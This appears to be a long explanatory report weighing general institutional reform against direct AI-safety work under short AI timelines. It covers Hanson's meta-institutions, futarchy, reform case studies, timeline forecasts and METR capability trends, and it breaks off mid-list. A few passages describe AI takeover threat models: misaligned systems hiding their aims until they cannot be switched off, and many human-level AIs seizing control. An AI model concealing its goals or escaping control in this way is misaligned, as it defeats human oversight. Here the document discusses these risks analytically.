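# Is It Worth Building Better Institutions When Advanced AI May Arrive Soon?

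## What meta-institutional work is, and why AI puts its value in doubt

Meta-institutional work is the effort to improve a society's general ability to make judgments and decisions, and to reform itself. Its supporters want better ways to vote, to fund and check science, and to forecast what a law will do, because they expect a society that reasons well to handle most of its problems better. People who work on malaria or nuclear war, by contrast, focus on one problem.

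Many people who find such reforms attractive also think that AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work may arrive within years or decades. If it does, a reform started now may mature too late to affect the decisions that matter most, and the same effort might do more good if it went directly to the risks from AI. Others see the prospect of such AI as a reason to pursue these reforms, because a society that decides badly in general will probably decide badly about AI.

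### Institutions and meta-institutions

Social scientists often describe institutions as the "rules of the game" in social life. *Institutions and Human Nature* takes this phrase from North (1990) and applies it to both marriage and democracy. In *Meta Institutions*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) puts more weight on what people do under the rules. He defines institutions as stable social contexts that "make and coordinate actions", such as elections, courts, clubs, peer review and shopping malls. An institution, then, is a stable arrangement of rules and roles through which people make and coordinate decisions.

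Hanson has used "meta-institution" in two senses. In 2009 it meant an institution that structures people's choice of other institutions. A constitutional convention is a clear example, since its members decide what courts and legislatures a country will have. In a later essay, Hanson used it for institutions that shape who listens to and believes whom on abstract topics, such as the effects of choosing one institution over another. These include universities, journals, grant panels, newspapers, think tanks and social media.

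The 2009 sense concerns authority, while the later one concerns credibility. Voters in a referendum on a new electoral system decide which system their country adopts, but the vote does little to establish which political scientists deserve a hearing. Referees at an economics journal influence which claims about electoral systems reach officials with a respected journal's backing, although they have no power to adopt a system. The later sense is also wider in one respect, because journals and universities sort claims about every abstract subject, not just institutional design. The two senses are connected because people choose institutions partly based on what they believe about them. Defining a meta-institution as an institution that shapes which other institutions a society adopts, or whom it believes about them, covers both senses.

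Institutions can be "meta" to different degrees. Hanson observes that people let most familiar institutions influence their choice of institutions at least a little, and that some are better suited to this role than others. His favourite candidate is the decision market, in which traders bet on what would happen if an organisation made a particular decision. He cares about the meta level because one choice of institution can influence many later policies.

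Readers of the 2009 essay disagreed about which institution does the job best. One commenter held that voting is the overriding meta-institution in any democracy, because every other institution survives only while voters tolerate it. The commenter thought voters are fairly good at judging institutions they have lived with but bad at judging ones that exist only on paper, which would explain why they have been slow to adopt new ones. The commenter allowed that this caution might be wise, given how many proposals disappoint. *The Link Archipelago* (2009), a blog post sympathetic to competition between governments, argued for mobility instead, on the grounds that if people could move easily between countries, their movements would show which arrangements work. Hanson doubted this and asked how migration could show whether a country has a good form of peer review. His objection has some force,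 because people who move country choose a whole bundle of institutions at once, so their choice reveals little about any single one.

### Three related labels

Much of this work goes by other names. In June 2020, Eli Tyre used the phrase "civilizational sanity interventions" for measures of any kind that would make a society as a whole think and decide more sensibly.

"Improving institutional decision-making" is the more established name, at least within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Moss, Clayton and Green trace it to a profile that Jess Whittlestone wrote in 2017 for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The current version, *Improving decision making in key institutions*, covers forecasting, prediction markets, structured techniques for group judgement, the governance of companies that build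 risky technology, voting reform, and ways to give future generations a voice in government. 80,000 Hours guesses that between 100 and 1,000 people work full-time on the kinds of intervention it finds most exciting. Because the people it consulted disagree a good deal about what to focus on, it recommends the area less confidently than it does AI safety.

The label also covers two different kinds of work. Some reformers try to make an institution better at reaching the goals it already has, for instance by training its analysts to forecast. Others try to change the goals, such as by requiring a ministry to consider the interests of people not yet born. Training analysts to forecast helps the world only if the institution's goals are worthwhile.

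"Civilisational adequacy" is the degree to which a society notices and solves the problems it has the means to solve. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, who defines adequacy relative to a benchmark. For example, a part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious opportunity to save that many lives at that price. He distinguishes adequacy from market efficiency, which means only that an observer cannot predict which way prices will move on average.

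A simplified model of medical research shows how inadequacy can last. Suppose researchers take up any project that promises enough citations for the labour, and grantmakers fund any project that brings enough prestige for the money. A cheap treatment that would do enormous good but bring few citations and little prestige will then go unstudied and unused, even though everyone is responding sensibly to their own incentives. One altruistic researcher cannot fix this alone, because no grantmaker will fund the project.

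How much of the real world resembles the model is a separate question. One of Yudkowsky's two main examples was the Bank of Japan, which he thought had kept money too tight for years until a new governor changed course in 2013. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* points out that Japan had no substantial, sustained inflation after the change, at least until 2022, although the bank was aiming for 2%. The critic argues that the episode therefore does not prove, as Yudkowsky thought it did, that a well-read outsider could see what a central bank had missed, but does not think the bank was wrong to print more money.

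### Sorting the hard cases

A housing reform can count as meta-institutional work if it changes how housing policy is made. A law that moves planning decisions from town councils to a regional authority does this, and it will go on shaping policy after the current dispute is over. Letting builders put up taller blocks near railway stations changes only one policy in one domain. Hanson draws the same distinction in *Policy vs. Meta-Policy*, which discusses a survey by the Cato Institute, an American think tank. Cato asked 51 scholars and pundits what one or two changes they would make, given a magic wand, to improve America's long-term growth. Of the 29 answers then visible, Hanson counted only four that would alter how the country chooses its policies. One was a modest measure, a larger budget for the federal agencies that collect economic data, which qualifies because officials would use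 the data in many later decisions.

Voting reform is meta-institutional work because elected officials create, fund and abolish other institutions. Changing from first-past-the-post to another voting method could therefore alter a long series of later choices. The classification depends on what a reform acts on, so it applies whether or not the new method is an improvement.

Prediction markets are harder to classify because they can serve different purposes. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event occurs, and the price gives a rough probability of the event. These markets now handle billions of dollars a month, much of it in bets on sport, which have no bearing on how a society governs itself. The Tony Blair Institute's *Prediction Worth Testing* describes more ambitious uses, in which citizens choose goals democratically and officials use markets to help reach them. One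 of its examples is mask policy in March 2020, where officials would have used a market to inform a single urgent decision. Another is setting budget rules or monetary policy. A budget rule is a lasting institution, so a government that used a market to choose one would be using the market as a meta-institution in Hanson's original sense.

Targeted institutional work is institutional change that people choose because it helps with AI in particular, such as founding a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The boundary between this and meta-institutional work is not sharp. Legislators might come to rely on the testers when deciding whose warnings to believe, and the body would then do for one subject what universities and journals do for many in Hanson's later essay. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says that better corporate governance at a firm that builds powerful technology improves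 decision-making and may also be one of the best direct ways to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

### Advanced AI and its arrival

Advanced AI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including AI research. Such systems could help build their own successors, and progress might then speed up sharply.

The date when advanced AI arrives is hard to define. *Broad Timelines* (2026) considers using the year in which AI systems could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs. Anyone could check this definition, but the paper finds two faults with it. A forecaster would still have to work out how that year relates to what people care about, such as the deadline for making AI safe. The forecast would also depend on the last few jobs, some of which employers may reserve for humans because the law requires a responsible person or clients want a personal relationship.

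AI timelines are a person's probabilities for when advanced AI will arrive. They are spread over many years, and the spread matters more to a reformer than the midpoint. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* includes an older example of such estimates.

| Chance of transformative AI | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
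| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Many forecasters now expect an earlier date, but the spread of possible dates is still instructive. On the best-guess figures, advanced AI had roughly a one in five chance of arriving by 2036, and about the same chance of arriving after 2100 or never. A voting reform that needed thirty years to take effect would be useless if AI arrived by 2036, but it would be in place well before an arrival after 2100.

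Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff might last many years, so governments could watch it, argue and adjust. A fast one might last months or less. What counts as fast depends on who has to react. Looking back at the response to covid-19, the essayist Gwern Branwen suggested that any takeoff quicker than several decades would be too fast for people to coordinate a response.

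In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. People who worry about this fear that developers may train misaligned systems, which pursue aims nobody intended, and that these systems may hide their aims while humans can still switch the systems off. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky argued that AIs no smarter than people could take over, in part because there could be so many of them.

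### The exchange between Wagner and Karnofsky

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and later joined the AI company Anthropic. In December 2022 he published *Racing through a minefield*, an essay about a company close to building very powerful AI. If the company moves too fast, it may cause a catastrophe, and if it moves too slowly, a less careful rival may cause one instead. He discussed remedies including agreements between companies not to race, which might violate antitrust law, and worldwide monitoring by governments to find and stop dangerous projects. He did not expect commercial incentives to produce such remedies.

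Jackson Wagner replied that the present world seems to lack the competence for any of this, and might not even agree that misaligned AI is a problem. Wagner noticed that others who feel the same despair conclude that a single company had better get AI right early, before politics becomes involved. Wagner thought this was a mistake because the world needs a second plan in case the early attempt fails. Wagner was drawn instead to new institutions such as prediction markets, better voting systems and charter cities (new cities with some freedom to write their own laws). Wagner suggested that widely used prediction markets might help society recognise the danger from AI sooner, and might even help governments choose a response.

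Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, had already imagined a world in which this works. Governments compete to adopt better ways of making decisions because early adopters grow faster than their rivals. In the story's United States, Congress debates a weighted index of national welfare, traders forecast whether each proposed law would raise or lower it, and most laws with favourable forecasts pass automatically. The wiser governments that result recognise the danger from AI and merge the leading projects into one international effort. Wagner wrote the scenario with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, and it took second place in the Future of Life Institute's contest for hopeful futures with AI, according to the institute's *Imagine a World*. Wagner did not offer it as a forecast, and warned that better governance might help a great deal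 in 2070 but hardly at all by 2030.

In the question to Karnofsky, Wagner also admitted that advanced AI might come soon, while these ideas might need decades to grow from small experiments into something that influences national decisions. Wagner still thought they deserved a place in a portfolio, if only because AI might not arrive until the second half of the century or later. The question was why Karnofsky did not work on them, and whether they were too indirect, too slow, or too likely to meet political opposition.

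Karnofsky called better institutions a good goal that could help, but gave two reasons for working on something else. First, he considers the timing mismatch that Wagner described a big problem. Second, he finds it very hard to identify specific reforms that would improve all decision-making, because the long-run effects of something like a new voting system depend on circumstances that will change.

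Evidence about AI progress bears mainly on the timing objection, which weakens the longer AI is delayed. That objection would also weaken if someone found a way to make reforms mature faster. The predictability objection would stand even if advanced AI were a century away, and a longer wait might strengthen it by allowing more time for circumstances to change. A record of general reforms that did roughly what their designers expected would answer this second objection.

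Karnofsky's alternative also involves changing institutions. He would first work out which specific measures would most reduce the largest risks, then look for institutional changes that would help the world judge and carry out those measures. This reasoning led him to safety standards for AI and to "nearcasting", the study of what people should do if advanced AI arrives in a world much like the present one. Wagner and Karnofsky both think institutions matter, but they disagree about whether to improve them in general or with AI in mind.

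The case for working on AI directly also depends on how much useful work there is to do, and Karnofsky sees more of it than he used to. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, published by 80,000 Hours as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said that AI safety now offers many concrete projects with clear goals, where people once had little to do beyond theorising and persuading. He also judged that humanity is handling the arrival of advanced AI about as badly as it could, but still put the odds of a good outcome at roughly even.

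80,000 Hours applies the same preference for direct work to other causes. Someone who thinks climate change is the most urgent problem could study the bias that leads voters and officials to neglect distant harms, but would probably achieve more by researching ways to cut emissions. The profile makes an exception for cases where nobody can put the solutions into practice until decision-making improves, because improving it may then be a necessary step. Wagner believes something similar about AI.

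## The argument that better institutions improve every later decision

Supporters of meta-institutional work expect it to improve many later decisions at once. Robin Hanson makes the fullest version of this argument in an essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where he asks what someone whose main skill is abstract analysis should write about in order to influence history. He answers that they should write about institutions, and above all about meta-institutions. The argument has four premises:

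1. Institutions shape history, and people can reason about them and change them more predictably than they can change culture or motivation.
2. Institutions change at identifiable points, through specific decisions that people can organise to influence.
3. Small, cheap trials can inform large choices.
4. The quality of institutions depends on the quality of the meta-institutions that judge proposals for them.

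If all four hold, a modest improvement in universities, journals or grant panels would lead people to choose better institutions, which would make better decisions throughout society.

### How well the premises hold

*Experiments about Institutions* (Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman, 2023) reports that nearly all economists now see institutions as the chief cause of the gap between rich and poor countries. The effects can also last for centuries. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, reviews some of this research in its *Longtermist institutional reform report* (Goth and Lerner, 2022), including a finding that ethnic groups from regions with a long history of organised states tend to have higher incomes even after they migrate elsewhere. But migrants leave their old courts and parliaments behind, so what they carry with them is probably closer to culture. Hanson accepts that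 culture is powerful but sets it aside as too hard to influence. He prefers institutions because they seem easier to understand and change. Much therefore depends on whether reformers can find the right moment and design.

Many institutional changes are decided on a particular date, such as that of a referendum or a vote in parliament, but it is harder to know beforehand which dates will matter. Callen and colleagues study "critical junctures", periods in which a country's institutions could take several different paths, and note that scholars usually identify them only afterwards. Scholars therefore neglect upheavals that did not lead to change, such as the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square, when some Chinese leaders considered a compromise. Callen and colleagues suggest regularly asking people what political institutions they expect their country to have. Widely differing answers would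 be a sign that several paths are possible. They tried the idea on survey data from Afghanistan, but nobody yet collects such answers on a large scale.

Reformers may not need to predict when an opportunity for change will come if they can prepare for it. Caleb Watney heads public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), he points out that the United States created NASA, the research agency DARPA and a major education programme within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik. He thinks events that nobody can foresee may create similar opportunities in AI policy, and he wants well-vetted proposals and draft legislation to be ready when they do.

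Hanson's claim about small trials also applies to his own plans, since he accepts in *Meta Institutions* that supporters of decision markets must show that the markets work on small issues before anyone will rely on them for big ones. Trials can teach people something about institutions. In one of the field experiments that Callen and colleagues review, political parties gave voters a say in choosing candidates, and the candidates chosen were closer to voters' preferences and had better records of providing services.

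A successful policy trial can mislead people about how the policy will work on a larger scale. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied four decades of trials that the Chinese government ran before deciding whether to adopt policies nationally. Their database covers 633 experiments, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. Most took place in localities richer than average (more than 80%, according to the working-paper version). Local politicians also put in extra effort and money that nobody could repeat across the country. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results.

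Officials may also ignore a sound result. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their communications with residents. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict adoption. The strongest predictor was whether the city had tested a change to a message it already sent or a completely new message. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and colleagues reported that both experts and practitioners had expected evidence to matter more. If cities often fail to adopt even small changes they have tested, a good trial of a new voting system will not persuade a legislature by itself.

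In the *Overcoming Bias* post *Needed*, Hanson describes many promising institutional designs backed by theory, laboratory experiments and even simple field trials. He says someone still has to adapt each design to the complicated setting where people would use it.

The last premise, about meta-institutions, is the most distinctive and the least secure. Hanson argues that the institutions that judge abstract arguments work unusually badly. He says leading academics gradually escaped outside accountability, first by replacing prizes for results with grants and then by adding tenure and peer review. Scholars now mainly try to impress others in their discipline, he argues, so an important insight may go unrewarded if it does not look impressive. Factions can also take over a field and make some topics or methods taboo. Hanson thinks the possible gains are large because a clever approach can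 be many times as productive as a standard one, and because society could measure and reward long-run progress in understanding. He gives no data for these claims in the essay.

Even if Hanson is right about academia, better judgement there will improve institutions only if the people who choose institutions act on it. The American cities had good evidence and mostly did not use it. Hanson concedes in another post on Overcoming Bias that better institutions can be very hard to put in place even when professionals can clearly identify them. Better journals would do little for reforms that experts already favour.

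The premise is stronger for meta-institutions that have authority over decisions. Romer's *Meta-Rules* describes how the United States changed the way it closes military bases. Members of Congress had tended to protect bases in their own districts, so they agreed to have an independent commission review the Defense Department's proposed closures. Congress and the president could accept or reject the whole list but not alter it. Five successful rounds of closures have followed since 1988. One change in how Congress decides therefore improved a series of later decisions, as Hanson's argument predicts, though all of them were about base closures. Congress also had an unusual advantage, because its members already agreed that the old rule was bad.

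### Shared capacity and the interests of future people

Another reason to expect wide benefits, Watney argues, is that "good outcomes are correlated" across policy areas. A government that can respond quickly when AI exposes new weaknesses in cyber defences is also more likely to speed up clinical trials for AI-designed drugs. Both tasks need legal authority, flexible funding, technical staff and the ability to carry out a plan. Failures can also spread, and Watney worries that a scandal over the government's use of AI could discredit efforts to strengthen the state for years.

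The correlation may be weaker evidence for reform than it seems. Some governments may do many things well because their countries are rich or their citizens trust officials, and a new agency would change neither. The benefits of a reform spread only if it improves something that many departments share. Faster hiring of engineers across the civil service would do this, whereas a bigger budget for an office that tests AI models would mainly help AI policy. Watney recommends both kinds of measure, so his argument supports targeted institutional work at least as much as general reform.

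In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2020), John and MacAskill start from longtermism, the view that improving the far future matters enormously because most people who will ever live have not been born yet. They argue that governments neglect those people in nearly every policy area because officials know little about the future and care more about the present, and because elections and short budget periods reward quick results. They propose four reforms.

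| Reform | How it would work | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutes inside government | Researchers report regularly on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies | US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–95 |
| Futures assemblies | Randomly selected citizens advise the government on behalf of future generations | Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, founded in 2016 |
| Posterity impact statements | Legislators publish the long-run effects of their bills | Environmental impact assessments |
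| A legislative house for future generations | An upper house must approve every law and looks only at its effects on future people | None |

John and MacAskill think governments could adopt the first three now, but they call the new legislative house speculative. One of their ideas is to set its members' pensions decades later, based on how well the members' decisions turned out.

Similar bodies have a mixed record. The Office of Technology Assessment produced 750 studies, and 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 survey rated its reports useful or better, but Congress still abolished it. Hungary's commissioner for future generations lasted from 2008 to 2012 and Israel's from 2001 to 2006. John and MacAskill infer that bodies with a veto or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government, so they would begin with advisory ones. An advisory body may survive because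 it threatens nobody, but for the same reason it may not change many decisions.

Goth and Lerner are sympathetic to such reforms but find the value of broad political improvements "very challenging to establish". They do not know how much short-term thinking harms the long-run future, or how much removing its causes would change policy. For now, Founders Pledge favours research and building credibility over policy experiments, which it considers riskier.

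### Wagner's case for experiments

Jackson Wagner complains that effective altruists usually take "improving institutional decision-making" to mean gradual influence within existing institutions. Wagner wants funders to also support many trials of radically different institutions. Most would fail, but a few might work so well that other places copied them. For example, countries might first use prediction markets for advice and later move on to futarchy.

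Futarchy is a form of government in which voters or their representatives decide what they want and betting markets determine which policies will achieve it. Hanson, who invented it, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he considers it his best idea. Suppose a city council wants to shorten the average commute and is considering a charge for driving into the centre. It opens two markets on the average commute in three years, one that applies if it introduces the charge and one that applies if it doesn't. If traders predict 31 minutes with the charge and 35 without it, the council introduces the charge. It then refunds all bets in the "no charge" market, and after three years it pays the traders in the other market according to the actual commute.

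The example also shows that the recommendation depends heavily on the goal. If the charge shortened the average commute by forcing low-paid workers out of jobs in the centre, the market forecast would still favour it, because the council asked only about commuting time.

New jurisdictions may be the best places to try such ideas. Friedman and Taylor (2011), in *Entry Barriers and Innovation in the Market for Governance*, argue that established governments are generally less willing and able to experiment than new ones. Organisational inertia holds them back, and because failed reforms can do serious harm, their caution is often rational. Charter cities could make experimenting easier, but they need a host country that will grant them legal autonomy and keep its promise. The economist Lant Pritchett doubts that host countries will do so, according to Cato Unbound's *Charter Cities Aren’t Necessarily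 Last Resorts* (2018). Honduras later repealed the law that allowed charter cities, and Evans (2024) could not find a successful charter city anywhere.

Wagner's strategy can tolerate many failures because one success could make up for them all if others copy it. The evidence from China and the American cities suggests that copying is the step most likely to fail, since a result may depend on local conditions and other governments may ignore it. The city trials also offer some support for gradual influence, because officials were most willing to adopt changes that fitted what they already did. But gradual work is unlikely to produce anything as different from present government as futarchy.

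### The effects of a general reform are hard to predict

Holden Karnofsky doubts that anyone can identify reforms that would improve decisions across the board. *Social Reform in a Complex World* (Barrett, 2020) explains why this is difficult. Reforms interact, so two changes that would each help on their own may do harm together. In Barrett's example, a country opens its borders and introduces generous welfare benefits, and new arrivals might then raise the cost of those benefits beyond what the country can afford. Even ten possible reforms can be combined in 1,024 ways. The order also matters, because a reform can provoke a backlash that reverses it or create interest groups that block the next one.

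*Complexity in Institutional Reform* (Faguet, 2025) introduces 14 case studies that include several such surprises. In 1998 Venezuela passed a criminal code that barred the police from arresting people merely to investigate them. Arrests fell by more than 80%, but police killings rose from 100–200 a year to more than 1,000. The government had not trained officers to gather evidence, and senior officers still felt pressure to punish suspected criminals. Colombia made similar changes a few years later, but retrained its police and hired prosecutors, and had little of this violence.

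The comparison with Colombia suggests that a careful observer might have foreseen the trouble in Venezuela. More generally, Faguet (2026) finds that across the cases, reforms always achieved their stated goals when their tools suited those goals, and never did when the two were badly mismatched. This is encouraging, although there were few cases and the researchers judged them in hindsight.

Karnofsky also has a higher standard in mind than achieving the stated goal. Colombia introduced elected regional governors in 1992 to open politics to new parties, and it succeeded. But the leaders who introduced the change did not expect it to help destroy a two-party system that had lasted since the 1840s. The immediate effects of a well-designed reform may be fairly predictable even when its long-run effects are hard to foresee.

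Barrett replies that reformers can rely less on prediction. People judge the results of a change better than they forecast them, so a society should make its institutions "better at getting better" by trying many solutions, keeping those that work, dropping the rest and learning from both. A national legislature could do this by treating its reforms as experiments and voting later on which to keep. Alternatively, regions could try different laws at the same time and copy the best. A reformer who follows this advice needs some confidence that the country will notice a mistake and be able to undo it, but does not need to know which voting system will be best in fifty years.

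This is a good answer mainly for mistakes that people can reverse. The method also needs several rounds of trial and correction. Watney doubts there will be a decade for these before AI transforms society, but hopes institutions can learn as much in a few years.

### Better decisions can serve bad aims

The Effective Institutions Project, which works to improve how powerful organisations make decisions, warns that an institution can become better at achieving its goals while the world becomes worse. Reformers who help an organisation reach its existing goals may help it benefit its own members at everyone else's expense.

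The project's answer is to assess each institution before trying to help it. One of its case studies is a campaign in Zürich that led voters in 2019 to roughly double the city's development aid, to about $8 million a year, and to require officials to consider evidence of cost-effectiveness. The project asked whether the city might use its new sophistication to help its own residents at others' expense, and found little cause for concern. Such checks make sense for a funder or consultant who can choose whom to help. But inventors have less control over who benefits from more general improvements, so the checks are less useful to someone who publishes a better forecasting method that any government or company can adopt.

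Politicians can also use reform for their own ends. After seizing power in Pakistan, General Pervez Musharraf set up a system of local government that Faguet says was meant to legitimise military rule and weaken the political parties. Musharraf's planners excluded the parties from local elections and created tens of thousands of public jobs that depended on the regime. The elected government that replaced Musharraf in 2008 abolished the system.

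One worry is that a more capable state would race harder to build advanced AI. Watney defines a capable institution as one that can accomplish the goals it sets, and a government's goal might be to build advanced AI before a rival does. Faster building permits would help it put up data centres, and better recruitment would help it staff a national project. Better forecasting might not restrain it, because two governments could understand that a race is dangerous and still race if neither can check whether the other has slowed down. They would need a way to verify an agreement, which wiser decision-making within each country would not necessarily provide.

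Watney's answer is to make institutions wise as well as capable, and to have them check one another. He wants Congress to be better able to oversee how the executive branch uses AI, and independent auditors to examine the companies that build it. Founders Pledge suggests working with smaller countries, because a mistake made with a less powerful government is less likely to cause great harm. But small countries also have less influence over AI, so working with them would bring much less benefit unless larger countries follow their example.

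A weak government would not prevent a race either, because companies can race without the state's help and a state that cannot enforce its own rules cannot slow them down. Whether improving a government's capacity helps therefore depends on the government's aims, and it is more likely to help where courts, legislatures and voters can restrain those in power.

### Going "more meta" has no obvious stopping point

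Hanson prefers meta-institutions to ordinary ones because each step up influences more decisions. But the same reasoning would favour the institutions that choose meta-institutions, and so on without end. Hanson raises part of this problem in *Meta Institutions*, where he asks what should evaluate meta-institutions and which institutions are biased towards others like themselves. For example, a committee of professors might favour peer review over prediction markets.

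According to Barrett, a society can avoid the regress by applying its method of reform to the method itself. A legislature that treats its laws as experiments can also experiment with how it runs and evaluates those experiments, without a higher body to supervise it. Congress did something similar when it gave up the power to choose among base closures. A commenter on Overcoming Bias observed that voters, too, often support constitutions and term limits that restrict what later voters can do. Institutions can therefore sometimes correct themselves, even when this means giving up power.

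Reforming a meta-institution instead of an ordinary one is worthwhile only if affecting more decisions makes up for the lower chance of success. Suppose that reforming the meta-institution would affect ten times as many decisions but is only a twentieth as likely to work. Its expected effect is then half as large, so the reformer should work on the ordinary institution. Each additional level also delays the benefits, because people must improve the meta-institution, use it to choose better institutions, and then wait for those institutions to make better decisions.

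## The argument that reform will come too late

Karnofsky's first reason for not working on general reform was that the timelines do not match. Written out in full, this objection has four premises:

1. General reform takes many years to affect important decisions.
2. Advanced AI will probably arrive sooner.
3. A reform helps only if it matures before advanced AI arrives.
4. Other work, such as technical research on AI safety, has no such delay.

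Wagner conceded much of the first premise when putting the question to Karnofsky, although some reforms are much quicker. The weak point in the logic is the word "probably", because a reform that will probably be late may still be worth attempting if it would do enough good when on time. The argument therefore needs estimates of how likely a reform is to be on time and how much good it would then do.

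### Delay as a discount

Suppose that, as long as advanced AI has not arrived, the chance that it arrives in the coming year is the same every year (a constant hazard). If the median arrival time is m years, the chance that AI has not arrived is one in two after m years, one in four after 2m, and one in eight after 3m. A reform with a lag of L years therefore matures before AI arrives with probability 2^(-L/m).

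If the median time until advanced AI arrives is four years, and the chance of arrival is the same each year, a reform that takes ten years has an 18% chance (2^(-10/4)) of being finished first. A two-year reform has a 71% chance. If the median is twelve years, the ten-year reform's chance rises to 56%.

| Reform lag | Median arrival in 4 years | Median arrival in 12 years | Median arrival in 24 years |
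|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71% | 89% | 94% |
| 5 years | 42% | 75% | 87% |
| 10 years | 18% | 56% | 75% |
| 30 years | under 1% | 18% | 42% |

These probabilities discount the value of a reform much as an interest rate would. Each extra year of lag cuts the reform's expected value by 16% if the median is four years, and by about 6% if it is twelve.

A large enough benefit can outweigh the discount. When the median is four years, a ten-year reform is a quarter as likely to mature in time as a two-year one, so it is the better choice if it would do more than four times as much good for the same effort. To match work that has its effect immediately, it would have to do 5.7 times as much good. With a median of twelve years, these multiples fall to 1.6 and 1.8.

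Supporters of meta-institutional work hope for multiples of this size, since a better way of choosing laws would affect nearly every later law. But the discount for AI arriving first does not include the ordinary risk that a reform fails. If there is only a one in ten chance that legislators adopt the reform, and the alternative is sure to succeed, the required multiple rises from 5.7 to 57. If the median time until advanced AI were one year, the multiple would exceed a thousand even for a reform that legislators were certain to adopt.

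### Where a constant hazard misleads

Few forecasters believe that the yearly chance of arrival is constant. Estimates from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, suggest that the yearly risk of an AI takeover will rise. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year at about 10%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. A constant 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years. Part of the gap may come from the assumption that companies take no proactive steps, because Christiano also thinks the one-year risk is well above 10% if developers go ahead without precautions.

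If the hazard rises over time, the formula underestimates the chance that a quick reform will mature before advanced AI arrives and overestimates the chance for a slow one. In an extreme case, advanced AI is certain to arrive between three and five years from now, with a median of four. A two-year reform would then be certain to mature in time, although the formula puts its chance at 71%, and a ten-year reform would have no chance.

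Uncertainty about the hazard has the opposite effect on slow reforms. Suppose a funder thinks current methods are equally likely to produce advanced AI soon, with a median arrival time of two years, or to stall, with a median of thirty. The funder's overall median is about six years. Putting six years into the formula gives a ten-year reform a 31% chance of finishing before AI arrives, and a thirty-year reform 3%. The correct figures are 41% and 25%, because if AI does not arrive soon, it will probably take a long time. The chance of a very late arrival therefore matters more than the median to someone considering a slow reform.

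Uncertainty about how long a reform will take also improves its chance of maturing in time. If the median time until advanced AI arrives is four years, a reform that is equally likely to take two years or eighteen has a 38% chance of maturing first, compared with 18% for one that always takes ten.

### When advanced AI may arrive

Much of the evidence that advanced AI will arrive soon comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that time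 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Those tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are getting better at designing tests, however. METR rates the newest ones "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were clearly below it.

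*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-estimated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. At METR's rate of growth, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months, which hardly matters to someone planning a ten-year reform.

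Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems have almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with thirty-minute ones, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The growth in time horizons since March 2025 started at about an hour, above the range where difficulty barely changes, so it cannot be attributed to the similar difficulty of short tasks.

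METR's study of Anthropic moved forecasters more than any other evidence in November. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the study found that AI capabilities at the company have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. It also reports that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

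The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to this report's definition of advanced AI, will arrive before 2028. Even at the lower end of that range, the constant-hazard formula implies a median wait of less than two years and gives a ten-year reform about a 2% chance of finishing in time.

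The group's forecasts have moved a good deal in one year:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.
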